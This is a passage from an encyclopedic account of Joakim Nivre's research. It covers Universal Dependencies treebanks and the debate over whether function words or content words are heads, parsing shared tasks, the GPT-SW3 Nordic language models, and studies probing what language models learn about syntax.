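In their reply, *Function Words in Universal Dependencies*, de Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman (2024) start from the work of the French linguist Lucien Tesnière, whose 1959 book founded modern dependency grammar. Tesnière's basic unit was the nucleus, which may be one word, like Finnish "huoneesta", or several, like English "from the room". Dependencies in his sense hold between nuclei. The words inside a nucleus are related in a different way, so asking which of them governs the rest is partly the wrong question.

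A UD analysis must be a tree over words, however, so one word in each nucleus has to be the head. De Marneffe and colleagues choose the content word because it is more likely to have a counterpart in other languages, where the function word often corresponds to an ending or to nothing. They mark the links inside a nucleus with seven special relations, including "det", "aux" and "case", and stress that readers must not interpret these as ordinary dependencies.

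This answers the charge of incoherence, but the defenders concede that UD trees do not show all the phrases of a sentence. They justify this choice by its purpose. The objection therefore still holds for anyone who wants a tree to show how a sentence divides into phrases.

UD's choice also causes a problem when a verb is turning into an auxiliary. In Swedish "hon kunde sjunga" (she could sing), "kunde" is an auxiliary, so "sjunga" is the head. In "hon gillade att sjunga" (she liked to sing), "gillade" is a main verb and the head. The verb "började" (began) is harder to classify, since speakers can use it with or without the infinitive marker "att". Annotators have to pick one analysis, and a small change in their judgement reverses which verb is the head. In SUD, the first verb is the head in all three cases.

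SUD's drawback is that it hides parallels between languages. "Huoneesta" attaches directly to the Finnish verb, but in English "room" attaches to "from", which attaches to "chased". A program that identifies the word for the place in a sentence would need different rules for Finnish and English.

The choice between function words and content words as heads also affects measurements. Osborne draws two trees for the same sentence in *The Status of Function Words in Dependency Grammar* (2024). With function words as heads, the average number of words between a head and its dependent is 0.3, and the head comes first in eight of the ten links. With content words as heads, the average is 1.4, and the head comes first in only two. A linguist could therefore classify the same language as head-first or head-last depending on the scheme.

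Software can convert UD treebanks to SUD almost completely, so users do not have to choose one style for good. The UD collection includes a treebank for learners of Chinese that researchers at Paris Nanterre University first annotated in a version of SUD. Nivre has also tried to use the nucleus in parsing. In a 2022 study of 20 languages, he and three colleagues had a transition-based parser combine the representations of the words in each nucleus, which gave small but consistent gains in accuracy for most languages.

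### Growth

Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists the size of every release up to November 2025.

| Release | Date | Treebanks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2015 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.0 | March 2017 | 70 | 50 |
| 2.7 | November 2020 | 183 | 104 |
| 2.11 | November 2022 | 243 | 138 |
| 2.17 | November 2025 | 339 | 186 |

Version 2.18 of Universal Dependencies, released on 15 May 2026, contains 38.2 million words in 2.34 million sentences, according to its archive record (Zeman, 2026). The project's front page still listed it as the latest release in November 2026, when the next one was due.

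Published counts differ, mostly because pages go out of date or round their figures. The project's front page gives "over 200 treebanks in over 150 languages", well below the counts in the release list. CLASP's June 2025 biography of Nivre gives nearly 200 languages, although the May 2025 release had 179. Nivre's abstract *Universal Dependencies*, last updated on the conference site in January 2026, gives 165. The release list is the safest source because each of its counts refers to a fixed set of files.

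The amount of data also varies widely by language. One treebank of Swiss German dialects has 100 sentences, while the largest treebanks have more than 100,000. Nivre put the November 2022 release at over 30 million words, so the total grew by at most about a quarter in the next three and a half years, while the number of languages grew by more than a third.

### Parsing from raw text

The CoNLL conference based its 2017 and 2018 shared tasks on UD, with Nivre among the organisers. Participants started from raw text and had to find the sentence and word boundaries themselves, whereas in 2006 they had received sentences already divided into words. The 2017 task had 81 test sets in 49 languages, and the Universal Dependencies page for the 2018 task lists 82 in 57 languages. A Stanford team had the best average labelled attachment score in 2017, at 76.3%, and a team from the Harbin Institute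 of Technology had the best in 2018, at 75.8%. The test sets changed between the years, so the small drop does not mean that parsers got worse.

In 2018, nine of the languages had little or no training data, including Breton, Faroese and Thai. A parser for such a language has to learn from other languages, which is much easier when all the treebanks use the same relations. Nivre's group in Uppsala relied on these shared relations in their entry, which Smith, Bohnet and colleagues (2018) describe in *82 Treebanks, 34 Models*. The group trained many of their models on several treebanks of one language or of closely related languages, and so covered all 82 test sets with 34 models. They came seventh of 27 teams for labelled attachment score.

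Even with a common scheme, scores for different languages are not fully comparable, because the treebanks differ in size and in the kinds of text they contain.

### Use in linguistic typology

Nivre says that UD began as a purely computational project and that linguists took it up later, especially typologists, who study how languages differ and what they share. Traditional typological databases put a whole language in a category, such as "verb before object". With a treebank, a researcher can count how often each order occurs. For example, *'Hot' and 'cool' languages at the UD workshop in Palma de Mallorca* (Levshina, 2026) announced a large-scale comparison of how languages express subjects.

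Researchers also study dependency distance, the number of positions between a word and its head. Long distances strain memory, and a 2015 study by Richard Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and Edward Gibson found that distances were shorter than expected by chance in all 37 languages examined. In a randomly ordered sentence of *n* words, the expected distance is (*n* + 1)/3, or 7 positions for 20 words.

In *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?*, Chen (2026) tested how far such results depend on the choice of treebank, using two treebanks from different sources for each of 38 languages in version 2.18. All 76 treebanks had shorter dependency distances than expected by chance. But swapping one treebank for another of the same language reversed nearly 40% of the pairwise rankings of languages, compared with about 50% if the figures were unrelated. The differences between treebanks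 of the same language were larger than small samples could explain.

Text type is one likely cause. Only the Arabic, Armenian and Italian pairs matched in genre, period, language variety, speakers and translation status. In the English pair, one treebank contained speech and the other contained blogs and web pages. Annotators may also apply the same guidelines differently. UD is therefore much better evidence for a pattern that holds in every treebank than for a claim that one language has longer dependencies than another.

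### UniDive and the 2025 shared task

UniDive, short for "Universality, Diversity and Idiosyncrasy in Language Technology", is a European research network that works on UD and related resources. Nivre helped lay the groundwork for this kind of research. He co-wrote the reports on two seminars, in 2021 and 2023, where the typologist William Croft and computational linguists such as Agata Savary discussed what is universal and what is idiosyncratic in languages.

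In 2025 UniDive ran a shared task that changed the UD scheme. The organisers objected to the role of word boundaries. Ordinary UD treats English "from" as a word with a place in the tree, but treats the Finnish ending "-sta", which does the same job, as a feature. Word boundaries can also differ between treebanks of the same language.

The new trees contain only content words, and function words become features of those words. *A Joint Multitask Model for Morpho-Syntactic Parsing* (Inostroza, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "From the AP comes this story". The tree omits "from" and "the", and "AP" receives the features "Case=Abl" (movement away) and "Definite=Def". This avoids the dispute over whether prepositions and auxiliaries should be heads or dependents, since they are no longer in the tree.

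The task covered Czech, English, Hebrew, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Serbian, Swedish and Turkish. The main score counted a word's features only if the word was in the right place in the tree. Inostroza and colleagues, from the University of Melbourne, came first in every language with a system built on the pretrained model XLM-RoBERTa. Their scores averaged 78.7% and ranged from 58.7% for Turkish to 88.9% for Portuguese. The best of the organisers' baselines, which worked from a few examples, averaged 47.3%.

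Word boundaries still caused many of the errors, because the system had to divide the text into words before analysing it. In development tests on Hebrew, which writes several function words together with the following word, the team raised the score from 75.2% to 84.5% by supplying the correct word boundaries. Telling the system which words were content words added only another 1.2 points.

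## Research and public statements on large language models

Nivre has helped to build language models and has also used treebanks to test what they learn about grammar.

### GPT-SW3

From about 2021, when he joined RISE, Nivre took part in developing language models for Swedish. The project produced GPT-SW3, a family of models for the Nordic languages and English. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built them with support from RISE, the chip maker NVIDIA and the research programme WASP. AI Sweden's *NLP Seminar Series* lists Nivre as head of natural language processing at RISE. The main paper on the models has nine authors, including two who worked at RISE, but Nivre is not one of them, so his contribution is unclear.

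In RISE's *Nordic model of GPT3 being developed*, an interview from shortly after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Nivre said that the largest finished model had 20 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. He said that a model with 40 billion would be ready in early 2023, and he expected one as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by the summer.

The release included the 40-billion-parameter model but not the larger one. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3* lists six models, with 126 million, 356 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 20 billion and 40 billion parameters. Selected users got access in January 2023, and AI Sweden released the models openly on 16 November 2023.

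Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023) write in *GPT-SW3* that the hardest part was finding enough good text. They collected about 320 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Swedish made up 35% of the training data, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic together another 35%, English 23%, and program code the rest. They knew of no suitable tests for text-generating models in the Nordic languages, so they compared the models by how well each predicted unseen text.

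In an Uppsala University interview of 10 May 2023, *The AI tool quickly became good at Swedish*, Nivre said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were superior even in Swedish, especially at giving relevant answers. He found this "a bit demotivating".

Researchers still use the smaller models. In *SAGA* (2026), a study of Nordic language models, the GPT-SW3 model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 87.3% for Danish on a measure based on automatic parsing, while Phi-4, a multilingual model with 14 billion parameters, scored 76.8%. The measure assesses grammatical form, so this result does not contradict Nivre's view that ChatGPT gave better answers.

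### The argument of the 2022 lecture

In his lecture to the Royal Swedish Academy of Letters on 4 October 2022, Nivre asked what the success of language models means for linguistics. He revised the text before it was published in 2023, as shown by its discussion of ChatGPT, which did not yet exist when he spoke.

He starts with an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. Shannon had people guess an English text letter by letter. The fewer guesses they needed, the less information each letter carried. He estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the figure would be about 4.75 bits. People guess much better than chance because they know the language's words and grammar, and also what is reasonable to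 say in a given situation.

Shannon assumed that anyone who knows a language can predict text. Developers of language models make the reverse assumption, that a model must acquire knowledge of a language to learn to predict text in it. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of *p*, its error is −log₂ *p* bits. When "pizza" follows "Lisa ate", a probability of 1/8 means an error of 3 bits, and a probability of 1/2 means 1 bit. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average error over a vast amount of text. For a language like English, the supply of text is almost unlimited.

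Nivre saw two possible explanations for the fluency of these models. Chomsky may have been wrong to think that producing new sentences requires syntax, or the models may learn syntax unaided if they have enough parameters and text.

He left the question open and proposed using annotated data to investigate it. Researchers can change a model's input systematically and observe the effect, or they can analyse its internal representations. In both cases they can test their hypotheses against the grammatical analysis in a treebank. He warned that some of the results so far were hard to interpret and contradicted each other.

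Nivre ended with a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology. About half thought solving important problems in the field would require representations of linguistic structure based on linguistic theory. Only a sixth thought more data and larger models would be enough to solve them all. The survey came out before ChatGPT and recorded opinions rather than results, and Nivre said that for the time being one could only guess who was right.

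### Which trees fit a model best

The result of any test that uses a treebank may depend on the annotation scheme. Nivre and three colleagues examined this effect in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar et al., 2020) by comparing UD with SUD, the alternative scheme that treats prepositions and auxiliaries as heads. They used two early pretrained models, BERT and ELMo, and treebanks for 13 languages.

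A probe is a small program that learns to extract some property from a model's vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the words. Kulmizev and colleagues adapted one by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, which works with two measurements:

- **Distance:** The probe learns a matrix *B* that makes ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖², the squared distance between the transformed vectors of two words, as close as possible to the number of links between those words in the tree.
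- **Depth:** A second matrix makes the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the number of links between that word and the root.

An algorithm then builds a tree by linking words that are close together, with the word nearer the root as the head.

With all of BERT's layers combined, the probe found the right head about four percentage points more often for UD than for SUD. In the layers that worked best, the gap was ten points or more for Italian and Japanese. The probe did better with SUD for Basque, and neither scheme had a clear advantage for Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

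The shape of the trees explains much of this. In "The dog chased the cat from the room", the longest path down from the root has two links in UD (from "chased" to "room" to "the"). In SUD it has three, because "from" comes between "chased" and "room". UD's lead tended to be larger in languages where SUD added more height to the trees, with a correlation of 0.82. Yet ordinary parsers learned the two schemes almost equally well, finding 89.9% of heads for UD and 89.6% for SUD.

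The UD advantage may therefore come as much from the probe as from BERT. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) call the study preliminary and list the probe among the likely causes, along with tree shape, word division and morphology. They conclude that a researcher who probes for one kind of tree cannot infer that the model contains that kind rather than another.

### What the tests can show

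*Schrödinger's Tree* appeared as a journal article in 2022. Its title refers to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's imaginary cat, which is both dead and alive, because studies of language models seemed to show that syntax was both present and absent.

Some of the evidence that it was present came from minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail, one grammatical and one not. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence or verb the higher probability. A model that relied on the nearest noun, "cabinet", would give "is" the higher probability. Many models did well on such tests.

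In tests of language understanding, however, BERT kept 70–90% of its performance on several tasks when researchers shuffled, repeated or deleted words. Extra training on syntactic trees also did little to improve results.

Kulmizev and Nivre argue that these findings conflict less than they seem to. Agreement and word order are signals of sentence structure, and a model may handle one signal without mastering the whole grammar. English agreement is usually a choice between two verb forms, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Conversely, a reader can still work out who is chasing whom when the words are scrambled, as in "chases the cats the dog", because "chases" needs a singular subject. Many of the understanding tasks also contain accidental clues, such as words shared by two sentences, that let a model find the answer without analysing either sentence.

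They also separate the questions of whether a model does learn syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to. One success proves that a model can learn something, but a failure does not prove that it can't. In 2016, for example, a neural network trained on plain text did badly at agreement, but two years later other researchers got good results in a similar setting.

Nivre's question about Chomsky concerns whether language models need knowledge of syntax, which is much harder to establish. If this knowledge improves a model's performance, it is useful but not necessarily indispensable. If performance stays the same, researchers still have to show that the model had learned syntax and that this knowledge affected its behaviour. Good scores on minimal pairs can support the idea that models learn syntax, but they cannot show that fluent language depends on it.

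Another objection Kulmizev and Nivre have to average scores is that parsers with good averages have gotten almost every instance of certain rare constructions wrong. They would keep the averages, which statistical tests require, but add detailed analyses and more languages.

### MultiBLiMP

Nivre and three colleagues went on to build a test for far more languages. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, present 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages, all concerning agreement between subject and verb. A program creates the pairs from UD treebanks in four steps:

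1. It finds a verb with a noun as its subject, as in "The boys walk".
2. It checks whether the language requires agreement. In the Dutch treebanks, 98.9% of plural subjects that precede the verb have a plural verb. In Turkish only 16.1% do, so a singular verb is not an error there and the program discards such cases.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that does not agree, which gives "The boys walks". The forms come from UD and from UniMorph, a database of inflected words.
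4. It selects up to 100 pairs for each type of agreement, with a balance of different words and of easier and harder sentences.

The researchers tested 42 large language models. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, with languages grouped by how common they are on the web.

| Model | Parameters | Rare languages | Medium | Common | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 90.2% |
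| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 72.6% | 92.0% | 95.7% | 85.8% |

Larger models did better, but the further training that turns a model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average. Models also made more mistakes when the correct verb form consisted of more pieces than the incorrect one.

The researchers also tested Goldfish, a set of small models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language. None has more than 500 million parameters, yet in 14 languages a Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that regional projects may serve neglected languages better than giant multilingual models in which those languages make up a small share of the training data. This conclusion supports the idea behind GPT-SW3, at least for grammar.

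The test covers many languages but only one feature of grammar, agreement. A high score therefore shows that a model can handle agreement in a language, but is little evidence of how well it handles the rest of the grammar. Indo-European languages are overrepresented, partly because this kind of agreement is common in them. With so many languages, the team could check only samples of the pairs by hand.

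### The evidence by 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, covering work up to July 2025, on syntax in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information from the models. Of 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

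The models did best on matters of form. On BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs, the median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement. It was below 75% for most phenomena in which grammar and meaning interact, such as the use of "any", which sounds normal in "I didn't see any" but odd in "I saw any".

The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. The evidence is also narrow, since 69% of the articles deal only with English and 30% of the results concern BERT. The review does not independently support MultiBLiMP's findings on agreement, because 77% of the accuracy figures for agreement outside the standard benchmarks came from MultiBLiMP.

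Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies intervened in a model to see whether syntactic information affects its output. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did so with four models and 15 languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They looked for a direction in a model's vectors that distinguishes, for example, "the man near the cabinet" from "the men near the cabinet". Replacing the singular value along that direction with the plural one makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely.

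They then used directions found in one language to change the models' predictions in another. This worked significantly better than in control tests, and better between languages with similar grammar. The study covered only three constructions, in simple sentences that followed fixed templates. Even so, it shows that the models use grammatical information shared across languages, which a probe alone cannot establish.

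The evidence favours one of Nivre's two explanations, that models learn a good deal of syntax unaided, but it does not settle whether they need syntax.

### Other research at RISE

Nivre's other work on language models concerns their cost and reliability. In the RISE interview he said that most ordinary companies could not afford the computers needed to run large models, and that his group was looking for ways to make the models more economical. In 2023 he published a paper with Luise Dürlich and Evangelia Gogoulou on the concept of resource efficiency in language technology.

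In 2024 Nivre co-organised HalluciGen, a shared task on hallucination (a language model's production of false or unsupported content). The publications he lists from the same period also include studies of how to continue a model's training in a new language and how to use models to build a database of the effects of extreme weather and climate events.

### Public statements, 2022–2023

Nivre's two interviews took place within about six months of ChatGPT's launch, and he made several predictions and proposals in them.

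In May 2023, Nivre told Uppsala University that ChatGPT always sounds convincing but that "there is no guarantee whatsoever that the answer is correct", because the model works with probabilities. He had given an example in the earlier RISE interview. When he asked ChatGPT about famous Swedish authors, it named Astrid Lindgren and then Gustav Vasa, a sixteenth-century king. The warning still applies in 2026, since a probable continuation of a text may be false.

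In the interview with RISE, Nivre doubted that language models would replace search engines or encyclopaedias, because ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021 and was expensive to retrain. He expected people to use models to write drafts, which they would then check and edit, and developers to combine models with search engines. Both predictions have come true. The 2021 cutoff is long out of date, and the leading chatbots can now search the web while answering.

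Nivre said in May 2023 that hospitals could not legally send patient data to ChatGPT and would need models that run in a closed system. Because this takes a lot of computing power, he suggested that Sweden's municipalities and regions might share a central IT infrastructure. AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025) describes similar work under way on Svea, a joint digital assistant for the public sector, with models adapted to the needs of municipalities, regions and government agencies.

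**A European model.** In the same interview he said that Europe was lagging behind in both business and research. He thought Sweden was too small for a very large project and suggested a European model, partly to avoid dependence on big American companies. Several now exist or are in development. EuroLLM got 96.7% of the MultiBLiMP pairs right in the European and other languages it was trained on. Google's Gemma 3, which is three times its size, got 97.1%. OpenEuroLLM is more ambitious, involving 20 organisations and aiming to cover all official EU languages, but in November 2025 AI Sweden still described it as an effort to catch up with international development.

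Nivre said in May 2023 that most of the world's 7,000 languages were "not even close to benefiting from this technology". He did not count Swedish among them, as it is in the top 100 by number of speakers and has a large presence online. He was more concerned about languages such as Sami and Meänkieli, a minority language of northern Sweden. Such languages will never have enough text for the usual methods, so he called for ways to train models with less data.

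This is still a problem. On MultiBLiMP, even the best model for rare languages was about 17 points less accurate in them than in common ones. Those rare languages at least have a UD treebank. Most of the world's 7,000 languages don't, so nobody could yet build such a test for them from UD data.
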